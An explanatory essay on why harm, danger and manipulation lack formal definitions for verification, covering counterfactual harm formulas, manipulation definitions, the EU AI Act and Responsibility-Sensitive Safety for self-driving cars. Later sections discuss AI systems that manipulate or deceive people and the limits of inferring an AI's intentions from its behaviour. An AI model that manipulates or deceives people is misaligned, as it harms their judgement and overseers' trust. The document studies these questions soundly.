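# Why harm, danger and similar concepts lack formal definitions, and what is used in their place

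## What a formal definition is and why a proof needs one

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers require. Makers of integrated circuits routinely rely on it, programmers use it to find bugs and security holes, and since the late 2010s researchers have been applying it to neural networks. People who worry about AI systems would also like to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful instructions or manipulates the person using it, or that a self-driving car always brakes at a stop sign. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of "harmful", "manipulates" or "stop sign", and nobody has written one that the field accepts.

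Proposals for dealing with this gap vary widely. Some researchers try to define harm through causes and their effects. Others replace it with quantities that instruments can measure. Others use a trained network or a set of labelled examples in place of a definition, or keep the rule in plain English and give up on proof, and some hold that no complete definition is possible. They are all responding to the same difficulty, which is that a proof needs a formal definition as input and harm lacks one.

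### What goes into a verifier

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure as having three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to prove, Φ. For a lift, S is the program that runs the motor and the doors. E is what the program has to cope with: people may press any button at any moment, and the cabin takes some time to stop. Φ is "the doors are never open while the cabin moves". The verifier decides whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the result is no, it usually also returns a counterexample, here a sequence of button presses that ends with an open door on a moving cabin. If the result is yes, some tools also return a proof.

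A yes answer covers every run that E allows, including runs nobody would have thought to test, but only for the properties in Φ. A lift with a flawless proof may still misbehave in a power cut if the engineers left power cuts out of E, or trap fingers if they left trapped fingers out of Φ.

Seshia and colleagues see problems with all three inputs to a proof about an AI system. The environment model, E, is hard to write for a setting like rush-hour traffic, where nobody can list all the variables that matter. The system model, S, keeps changing if the network keeps learning. The formal specification, Φ, is a mathematical statement of what the system must do, exact enough for a machine to check a proof of it. They ask what that specification would be for a module that tells humans apart from other objects. Harm and danger also belong to Φ.

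### A property that fits on one line

Suppose a program f takes a list of numbers a and should return the same numbers in order. "In order" is easy to write down. If the output is the list b, then

$$\text{for all positions } i<j:\quad b_i \le b_j .$$

This is not yet enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it perfectly. In Princeton University's *Sort*, a teaching text for the proof assistant Coq (a program that checks proofs step by step), the full requirement therefore has two halves:

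$$\forall a:\quad \mathrm{Permutation}(a, f(a))\ \wedge\ \mathrm{sorted}(f(a)).$$

If a program sorts a list of numbers, its output must be a rearrangement of the input, and it must be in order. "Rearrangement" is defined by matching up the entries of the two lists, and "in order" is defined by comparing numbers. A proof replaces each term with its definition until only logic and arithmetic remain, then shows that the resulting statement is true.

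Now write the corresponding requirement for a chatbot f that receives a prompt p:

$$\forall p:\quad \neg\,\mathrm{Harmful}(f(p)).$$

The statement is well-formed, but "Harmful" is only a name in it. The proof has no definition to substitute for that name, so the verifier cannot check whether a given string of characters satisfies "Harmful".

Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the set of all things it applies to, from its intension, the rule or condition that decides whether it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates the difference with "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both designate Venus but differ in meaning. The extension of "square number" is the infinite set 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and its intension is "the product of some whole number with itself". A formal specification gives an intension that a machine can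 apply, and the extension follows from it. Nobody has such an intension for harmful messages, and nobody can list the extension either, because there is no limit to the messages one could write. People do have views on a large number of individual cases.

The other pair of terms, verification and validation, separates what a proof establishes from what it leaves unproved. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* cites the computer scientist Barry Boehm's question for verification, "Am I building the product right?", and his question for validation, "Am I building the right product?" Proving that a sorting program meets the two-part formula above is verification. If the customer wanted a list of people sorted by surname and the program sorts them by first name, the proof still holds because the program meets its specification. Validation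 would reveal that the customer has the wrong list.

Validation cannot itself be a proof, because it compares a specification with an informal intention. The Princeton University text quotes Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." As a partial remedy, it recommends writing the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. For sorting, one version compares neighbouring entries and the other compares every pair. This catches accidental errors, but not a misunderstanding shared by both versions.

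Even ordinary words are hard to define precisely. A car's specification might require it to detect pedestrians, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". Read strictly, that leaves out somebody in a wheelchair. The white paper suggests writing "person" instead, which is closer to what the engineers meant. A reader can validate a specification of sorting in a minute by looking at it, but a specification of harm that looked complete would probably need years of argument over cases like the wheelchair.

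### Three concepts that resist, for different reasons

Even a concept as clear as a stop sign, which people recognise at a glance and hardly ever disagree about, is hard to define formally. A car's neural network receives an image as a long list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel, so a formal definition has to be a condition on those numbers. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that this condition would need to capture every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. People's handwriting also varies so much that it easily defeats attempts to say which combinations of pixels make up the digit four, according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016).

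Describing an object in higher-level terms leaves those terms to be defined. If a pedestrian is defined as an upright body with a head and two legs, a verifier that has only pixels needs definitions of "head" and "leg". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. The logical formula is easy to write, but the concepts inside it have no complete definition either. It is still possible to write partial conditions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for car electronics, gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule can eliminate some false detections, but it falls far short of defining a pedestrian.

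Xie and colleagues also argue that the full definition is unlikely ever to be found. If engineers could write a pixel-level definition of a stop sign, they could run it as a program to detect stop signs, and nobody would need machine learning for the task. Engineers train networks because all attempts to write such a program failed, so the tasks that need a learned component are the ones that lack a definition.

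This argument works well for recognition tasks, but it doesn't cover everything that networks do. The definition of "sorted" doesn't include a method of sorting, and checking that two numbers multiply to a third is far easier than finding the two numbers. When checking an answer is easier than producing one, a learned system can be useful even if a full definition exists. Detecting stop signs is different, because a formal definition that could be checked against an image would already do the whole job. The same is true of filtering harmful text. If a formula could separate harmful messages from harmless ones, companies would use it instead of training models to do so.

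"Harmful instructions" are harder to define formally than stop signs. Whether an image shows a stop sign depends almost entirely on the image. Some function from pixels to "yes" or "no" gets it right, since human eyes and brains compute something close to it, but nobody can write that function down. Whether a set of instructions is harmful depends on what happens after somebody reads it. A nurse could use a paragraph on the lethal dose of a common medicine to avoid an accident, and a poisoner could use the same paragraph to kill someone. No function of the text alone can return "harmless" in the first case and "harmful" in the second. One could coherently define harmfulness by the text's expected effect on everyone likely to ask for it, but that definition needs a model of the readers, of what they could have found out elsewhere, and of what they would do with the text. The definition of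 Φ would then contain a large part of E, the input that Seshia and colleagues already thought might be impossible to write for a city street.

Whether a message is manipulative depends on facts about people's minds. "I'd hate for you to regret this" may come from a friend who is honestly worried, or from a salesman who has noticed that the customer is anxious and means to exploit it. To tell the two apart, one needs to know the sender's aim and something about the receiver, since pressure that one person shrugs off can override another's judgement. A formal definition would have to include variables for intentions and beliefs, which no instrument can measure. When the sender is an AI system, it is not even settled what having an aim would mean. The white paper describes a large semantic gap between a concept such as "human" or "opinion" and the image or text that the system receives. An image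 of a stop sign at least contains the information needed to close that gap, but the text of a message often doesn't contain enough to show whether it is manipulative.

### What verifiers do prove about neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks exist, they work, and they compete in an annual contest. The property they most often prove is robustness. Let f be a network that takes an image and returns a label. Fix one image x*, a measure d of the distance between images, and a small number ε. The network is robust around x* if

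$$\forall x:\quad d(x^*, x)\le \varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x^*).$$

A network is robust at an image x* if every image within distance ε of x* gets the same label as x*. This property became important because researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see could change a network's answer. One family of verifiers proves robustness by searching for a violation. The verifier expresses the network's arithmetic as a formula and adds the condition that some image x within ε of x* gets a different label. If a solver shows that the formula has no solution, the network is robust at x*. Any solution is an image that violates the property.

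The formula refers only to a distance, a threshold and the network's own output, not to whether the image shows a stop sign. Suppose x* is a photograph of a red balloon that the network classifies as a stop sign. The verifier may well prove robustness there, which would mean that the network makes the same mistake on all images within ε of x*. The proof also covers only those images. If x* does show a stop sign, a second photograph of that sign from across the road differs in most of its pixels and lies far outside ε.

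Requiring robustness around every possible image would force the network to give all images the same label, since one can get from any image to any other in steps smaller than ε and the label may not change at any step. The global version in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) therefore requires only that outputs be similar, and its users have to define "similar". Ideally, a guarantee would cover the images that a camera will actually capture, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. The common workaround is to draw a small region around each training example and prove properties within it. This is part of the reason robustness is popular. According to the related-work survey in *Towards Safety Verification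 of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), research gravitated to properties of this kind because they don't require anyone to characterise a set of images.

Verifiers can also prove properties with real-world content if someone has already expressed the concepts in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its five inputs are measurements such as the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one of its required properties: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This property is about danger, but it can be written as intervals on the five inputs and a condition on the output, because the sensors supply distances and angles and "directly ahead" is just a range of angles.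 If the same network received a camera image instead, "an intruder directly ahead" would be as hard to define as "stop sign". Xie and colleagues propose training a second network to recognise stop signs and using it in the formula in place of a definition, which raises the question of what the proof establishes about actual stop signs.

### Checking research done by AI systems

The gap has become more pressing because AI developers increasingly use AI systems to do research, including research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Somebody has to check the results, and expert reviewers are slow and few. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not.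 Its example of a crisp task is proving a theorem. It lists compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of current models, and a proof checker can easily catch these once the proof is in a form it can read. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most optimistic about automating the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. Most of what people want to know about an AI system's alignment, such as whether it is honest or whether it would harm someone if it could, has no formal statement, so a proof checker cannot verify it. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as the system's score on a test of honesty, and judge how much the score reveals about honesty itself. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of those judgements to be systematically wrong without anyone noticing.

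## The view that harm can be defined through causes and comparisons

The most direct response to the missing definition is to write one, as Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) did in *Counterfactual harm* and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) did in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Both papers start from the ordinary idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and both turn it into a formula that a computer can evaluate and that could replace the word "harm" in a proof. Each formula needs inputs, however, and much of the argument between the two groups is about how to choose them.

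Philosophers had already done much of the groundwork for the formal definitions of 2022. The most widely accepted theory is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened had someone acted differently. Other theories drop the comparison. Elizabeth Harman's, for example, holds that one harms people by causing them pain, disease, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although owning half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. The philosopher Ben Bradley reviewed the field in 2012 and thought the counterexamples to the comparative account looked fatal. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions. The 2022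 definitions are partly an attempt to show that he gave up too early.

### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose 100 patients have a disease that kills half of them if nobody treats it. Drug A saves 30 of the 50 who would have died and kills nobody. Drug B saves all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have recovered on their own.

| What happens to the patient | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
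| Lives with or without the drug | 50 | 30 |
| Lives only because of the drug | 30 | 50 |
| Dies only because of the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Dies with or without the drug | 20 | 0 |
| **Alive after treatment** | **80** | **80** |

If two drugs have the same survival rate but only one ever kills patients, a hospital that records only who took which drug and who survived will find no difference between them. Richens and colleagues motivate their definition of harm with a similar pair of treatments, and report that doctors systematically favour the one that never kills.

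They express the difference with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. The equation fixes the variable's value from the variables that directly influence it and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Here the variables are the treatment and survival, and the background factors are whatever in a patient's body determines how he responds. To find out what would have happened to a patient who took drug B and died, one works out which background factors are consistent with his death, then sets the treatment to "none" and recalculates the outcome with the same background factors. Everyone who dies on drug B in this example would have lived untreated, so the result is survival.

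Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, U a function that gives the person's welfare, and ā the baseline, the action to compare against. The harm of a is then

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the baseline action might have produced. Each term is the amount by which actual welfare falls below welfare under y*, or zero if it doesn't, multiplied by the probability of y* given what actually happened. If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the baseline is no treatment, the expected harm of a drug is the share of patients who die on it and would have lived without it, which is 0 per 100 for drug A and 20 per 100 for drug B.

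The "max" stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way, but with gains in place of losses, and prove that the change in average welfare equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This change is 30 − 0 for drug A and 50 − 20 for drug B, so anyone who maximises average welfare will be indifferent between them. To avoid this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from welfare, where λ measures how averse to harm the decision-maker is. With λ = 1, drug A scores 80 and drug B scores 60.

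### Why records of outcomes are not enough

Penalising deaths that follow drug B more heavily than deaths that follow drug A is not a general substitute for a causal model. It works for the patients in the table, but it fails in a second population where the drugs have swapped roles, so that A saves 50 and kills 20 while B saves 30 and kills none. The survival records of the two populations are identical, so any score computed from them must be identical too. If the score favours A, patients in the second population get the drug that kills 20 of them, and if it favours B, patients in the first population do.

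Richens and colleagues prove a general version. An action is needlessly harmful if some other action gives at least as much expected welfare with less expected harm. For any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and actual outcomes, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which maximising the objective permits needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the changed environment. The proof needs only the mild condition that, for the baseline and two other actions, welfare depends on the outcome and not just on the choice of action. Its main step is the one above, a pair of environments with the same statistics but opposite facts about harm. A definition of harm that used only actual outcomes would fail for the same reason, because the same actions would have to count as harmful in both environments.

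The theorem shows that a bad change of environment exists, but not that one is likely. It also assumes the comparative account of harm, since a person who cares only about how many patients survive loses nothing by being unable to tell the drugs apart.

Randomised trials don't remove the difficulty either. Suppose a trial finds that 80 of 100 patients survive on a drug and 50 of 100 survive without it. Nobody observes the same patient in both conditions, so the trial cannot show how many of the 20 patients who died on the drug would otherwise have lived. The drug could kill anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per 100, and it saves exactly 30 more than it kills. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the range when the causal model is unknown. That guarantees that the decision-maker never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than intended, but it also assigns a harm of 20 per 100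 to drug A, which is harmless. Narrowing the range requires knowledge from outside the trial, for example that the drug has no way of killing anybody.

Richens and colleagues demonstrated their approach with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to pooled data from randomised trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. They measured harm against a dose of zero, so a patient is harmed if his symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by 2%.

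Those percentages come from the model and depend on its assumption that the same random differences between patients operate at every dose, but they suggest that the highest-scoring dose can cause a lot of avoidable harm. A more familiar safety rule, which penalises variable results, also leads to lower doses here. But Richens and colleagues show that if outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and the drug reduced that variation, this rule would lead to a dose with a smaller average effect and more harm than the dose that maximises the average.

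### Harm as causing a bad outcome

The comparative account has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces an outcome before another cause can. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would otherwise have killed him hits his body. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so a simple comparison implies that it did him no harm, which most people find absurd.

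Beckers and colleagues borrow their solution from the theory of causation, which has long had the same problem. Under the simple test, something is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Halpern's more refined test lets one hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

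Their definition also needs a default level of welfare, d. Suppose somebody does x and the outcome is o. The action x harms a person if o is worse for her than the default, and if there is an alternative x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′:

$$u(o)<d\quad\text{and}\quad u(o)<u(o').$$

They call the harm strict if, in addition, switching to x′ would not have led to something worse. In their example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If it had not steered, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. When "hits the stationary car" is held at "no", not steering leaves Bob unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm was not strict, because without holding that fixed, not steering would have been worse for him. Bob replies that the car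 could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes alerting as an option, and Bob is right that he would have swerved to safety, the harm is strict.

In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the same researchers extend the definition to amounts. The harm relative to one alternative is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all alternatives. They illustrate it with a waiter who can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill. If a customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the formula compares the $1 with the $5 she could have left, since a tip of $20 was out of reach. If she has $30, it compares what she leaves with $20, since the waiter had no claim to more.

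The default also separates harming from failing to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin gets no clubs, the definition also implies that he wasn't harmed. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip has a stronger claim to have been harmed, because tips are customary there and he depends on them. The two cases can have the same causes and welfare levels and differ only in the default. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a baseline action, which is keeping the clubs for a friend but handing them over for a shop assistant whose customer has already paid.

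### The dispute between the two groups

The two definitions give different amounts of harm for the drugs. In the original example, one drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, and the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both produce 80% survival. Richens and colleagues calculate a harm of 0 per 100 for the first drug and 10 per 100 for the second, because half of the people the second drug kills would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues calculate 16 and 20. The 16 are patients who die on the first drug but would have lived on the second. The 20 are all the patients the second drug kills, because it kills them before the disease can.

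With survival as the default, the method of Beckers and colleagues finds the two drugs equally harmful for the 100 patients in the table. All 20 people who die on drug A would have lived on drug B, and all 20 who die on drug B would have lived on drug A or on nothing. If drug B were not available, drug A's harm would fall to zero. Richens and colleagues think this misunderstands what harm means in medicine, where a drug that works less well than another for some patients is called less effective, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues think that a patient who dies when an available treatment would have saved him has a complaint, and that comparing each drug only with doing nothing ignores that complaint.

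Their own objection is that under the no-treatment baseline a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The strength of this objection depends on λ. An untreated population scores 50 and drug B scores 80 − 20λ, so above λ = 1.5 the rule of Richens and colleagues ranks no treatment above drug B. Some people will see that as a fair reading of "first, do no harm", and others as a reason to reject the rule. Richens and colleagues can also change the baseline. When guidelines require a treatment, they use that treatment as the baseline, so a doctor who withholds it counts as causing harm.

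Beckers and colleagues also describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient who turns out to have a rare and terrible allergy. If the guideline sets the baseline, the doctor took the baseline action, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the baseline is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally right action. Here, they argue, the sensible comparison is with giving no medicine.

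Richens and colleagues offer a second formula for preemption, which measures harm along chosen causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, the modeller ignores the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that no principle determines which paths to choose, so the modeller can adjust them until the answer looks right. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from Eve, who is about to torture him to death. The causal models are identical apart from the labels, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case and would hesitate to say so in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, one that ignores what Eve would have done and one that takes it into account. Neither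 formula can separate the cases without a change of input, which for Beckers and colleagues could be a lower default for a man who is certain to die.

Richens and colleagues offer counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. The rival definition allows us to imagine a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The soldier then survives, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him, even though no rescue could have saved him. Richens and colleagues also object that the rival definition is very hard to compute, because it requires a search through alternatives and through sets of variables to hold fixed, and that it cannot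 handle the continuous range of doses in the aripiprazole model. Beckers and colleagues accept that the worst case is intractable, but they expect most real cases to involve few variables and note that the simpler causal test, which takes much less computation, often suffices.

### What the formulas need from outside

Both definitions are fully formal. A user has to supply a causal model, a welfare function and a baseline or default, and in some cases must also choose paths or decide which options to include. Both groups present the freedom to choose a baseline as a strength. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may be disagreeing about the default, and that stating the default makes the disagreement precise.

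In a proof, the verifier can check the formula, but somebody has to do the harder work of validating its inputs, which are the causal model, the welfare levels and the baseline. That is feasible for a drug with a binary outcome and a placebo group, but much harder for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot tells a man how to make a poison, and he kills someone with it. Without the chatbot, he would have found the recipe through a search engine an hour later. If the baseline is that the chatbot stays silent, the simple version of counterfactual harm is zero, because the victim would have died anyway. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the chatbot's answer harmed the victim. A developer could defend either conclusion, but would need a causal model of what the man would have done.

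Adding up harm over many people requires further choices. *Quantifying Harm* considers driverless cars that could cut the risk of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million per trip by travelling at 80% of the speed limit. If death is bad enough, minimising expected harm means choosing the slower car, but most people drive at the limit and want their car to do the same. Beckers and colleagues can match that preference by treating the tiny probabilities as zero. Elsewhere they note that people exaggerate small risks, as when many Americans switched from flying to driving after the attacks of September 2001. They leave open how far policy should follow people in ignoring or exaggerating small risks.

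### Later uses of the definitions

The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* applies these ideas to a dispute in precision medicine, the tailoring of treatment to individual patients. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating if the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients whom the treatment would kill, and seem to favour treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. For drug B this requires 50 > (1 + λ) × 20, which again fails above λ = 1.5. Beckers and colleagues point out that this is in effect the approach of Richens and colleagues with no treatment as the baseline, so it faces the same objections.

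Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use counterfactual harm to ask what an observer can learn about an AI system's own estimate of the harm it does. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it is observed. Many different causal models fit the same behaviour, so the observer can only bound the system's estimate of harm. For the drugs, the bounds are 0 to 20 per 100, the same as from the trial. So somebody who watches a medical AI prescribe drug B, and sees all the results, still cannot tell whether its model implies that, of every 100 patients, it is killing 20 who would have lived or none at all. The formula printed with the theorem gives 30 to 50 per 100 instead, because it bounds the share of people who would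 do well under either decision, which doesn't match the paper's definition of harm.

### Manipulation

Definitions of manipulation usually involve more than harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that they depend on four factors: whether the system has an incentive to change a person, acts intentionally, acts covertly, and harms the person. The paper proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human, or another agent, intentionally and covertly. This definition leaves out harm, so tricking someone into giving up smoking could qualify.

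Causal models give a fairly clear account of incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram that links a system's decision to the score it maximises. The system can have an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, only if a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the score. A video recommender scored on clicks may have such a path, because it can gain by making users' tastes easier to satisfy.

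Intent also has formal definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an effect if the effect is part of what makes its action worth choosing, so that some other action would have been at least as good had the effect been certain to happen anyway. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) builds on this kind of test to define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Applying either definition requires knowing the agent's own causal model and goals, and Bellot and colleagues' result shows how little behaviour alone may reveal about that model.

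Covertness is the least developed of these concepts. One could call an influence covert if it would stop working once the person understood it, which is again a counterfactual. But this test may count some honest influences as covert, such as a placebo given in good faith, and it misses some manipulative ones that still work on people who know about them. Harm is difficult to define here because the definitions above take a person's welfare function as given, whereas manipulation can change what she wants. If an app gets someone hooked on gambling and she then says she enjoys it, whether the app harmed her depends on whether one judges by her earlier or later preferences, and no formula settles that choice.

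The European Union's AI Act combines several of these elements in ordinary language. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead a person to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This is a counterfactual test with a harm condition. The Act covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the technique, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove that anyone intended it. The Act doesn't formally define "manipulative". A court can apply the thresholds "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" to the evidence in a case, but a verifier would need a number for each.

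## The view that danger should be defined by measurable quantities for the whole system

People already use numbers to limit some dangers. A speed limit is a number, and so is the maximum load of a lift. If engineers can state a requirement in such terms, they may never need a definition of "harm" or "pedestrian". Seshia and colleagues propose this as a way around the missing specification. They think that specifying a learned component is hard, and perhaps impossible when the task comes close to imitating human judgement, but they also think it may be unnecessary. People want a pedestrian detector so that the car doesn't hit anyone, so engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while it moves:

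$$\forall t,\ \forall o:\quad v(t)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{dist}(o,t)\ge d .$$

Here v is the car's speed at time t, dist is its distance from an object o, and d is the minimum distance. The formula doesn't mention the neural network or the kind of object. Seshia and colleagues call this a system-level specification and believe that such specifications are easier to write than component specifications in many if not most cases.

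The change also affects which of the network's mistakes matter. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but the car still brakes in time, the car has met the requirement, whereas if it mistakes the cyclist for a shadow, the car may hit him. Testers of an emergency braking system can therefore work backwards from the requirement and look for images in which the network overlooks an object within braking distance.

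Seshia and colleagues propose that the car monitor, as it drives, whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold, since they don't expect engineers to prove everything before it leaves the factory. They also mention designs in which a simple, verified backup can take over from a complicated component that makes errors.

### A formula for dangerous driving

A fixed minimum distance is too crude for traffic, since two metres is plenty in a car park and far too little on a motorway. A car also cannot guarantee any distance on its own, because other drivers can swerve towards it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye give the example of a car surrounded by other cars. Whatever it does, one of them could hit it, so a requirement that rules out every collision would keep the car off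 the road. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires only that the car never cause an accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formula because they thought road tests could not show that self-driving cars were safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The researchers assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, and calculate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Testers would have to repeat those miles after every change to the planning software.

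RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything others might do, so they assume a reasonable worst case, which RSS expresses in numbers. It formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

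The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The car behind needs some time to respond, may even be speeding up during that time, and then brakes no harder than the model requires. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}.$$

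Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), so v_r = v_f = 20, and the response time ρ is 1 second. The rear car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes by at least 4 m/s². The front car brakes by at most 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Distance the rear car covers during the response time at its initial speed | 20 m |
| $\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2$ | Extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 1 m |
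| $(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2/2a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | Distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
| $-\,v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | Distance the front car covers before it stops, which adds to the available room | −25 m |
| $d_{\min}$ | Smallest safe gap | **56.5 m** |

Once the gap is smaller than this, the situation is dangerous by definition, and the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², and afterwards it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it may not set off.

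Induction over time proves that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later shrinks to the threshold, the car begins its proper response, and the threshold is defined to be large enough for that response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument then applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this part of the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

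Unlike the causal definitions of harm, RSS requires no estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because it depends only on whether a collision is possible if everyone stays within certain bounds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also chose their definitions to make proofs easy. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. If they had also required cars to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a car could have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

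The required gap depends heavily on the bounds. German rules let an automated car assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², according to the engineering association IEEE (2022), and this increases the gap in the example to 61.5 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 81.5 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. With the example's original bound for the front car, the gap would shrink to about 36 m if the rear car could guarantee 6 m/s² of braking instead of 4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

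Even the form of the equation is a choice. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose a car's manoeuvres and checks them against formal traffic rules, because rules written into a prompt can be ambiguous. Its formula for the safe distance in German traffic law leaves out acceleration during the response time. For the two cars in the example it gives 45 m, so a gap of 50 m is safe under this formula but dangerous under the one that includes that acceleration. This disagreement is easier to deal with than a dispute about the baseline for harm, because engineers can measure how cars accelerate and brake.

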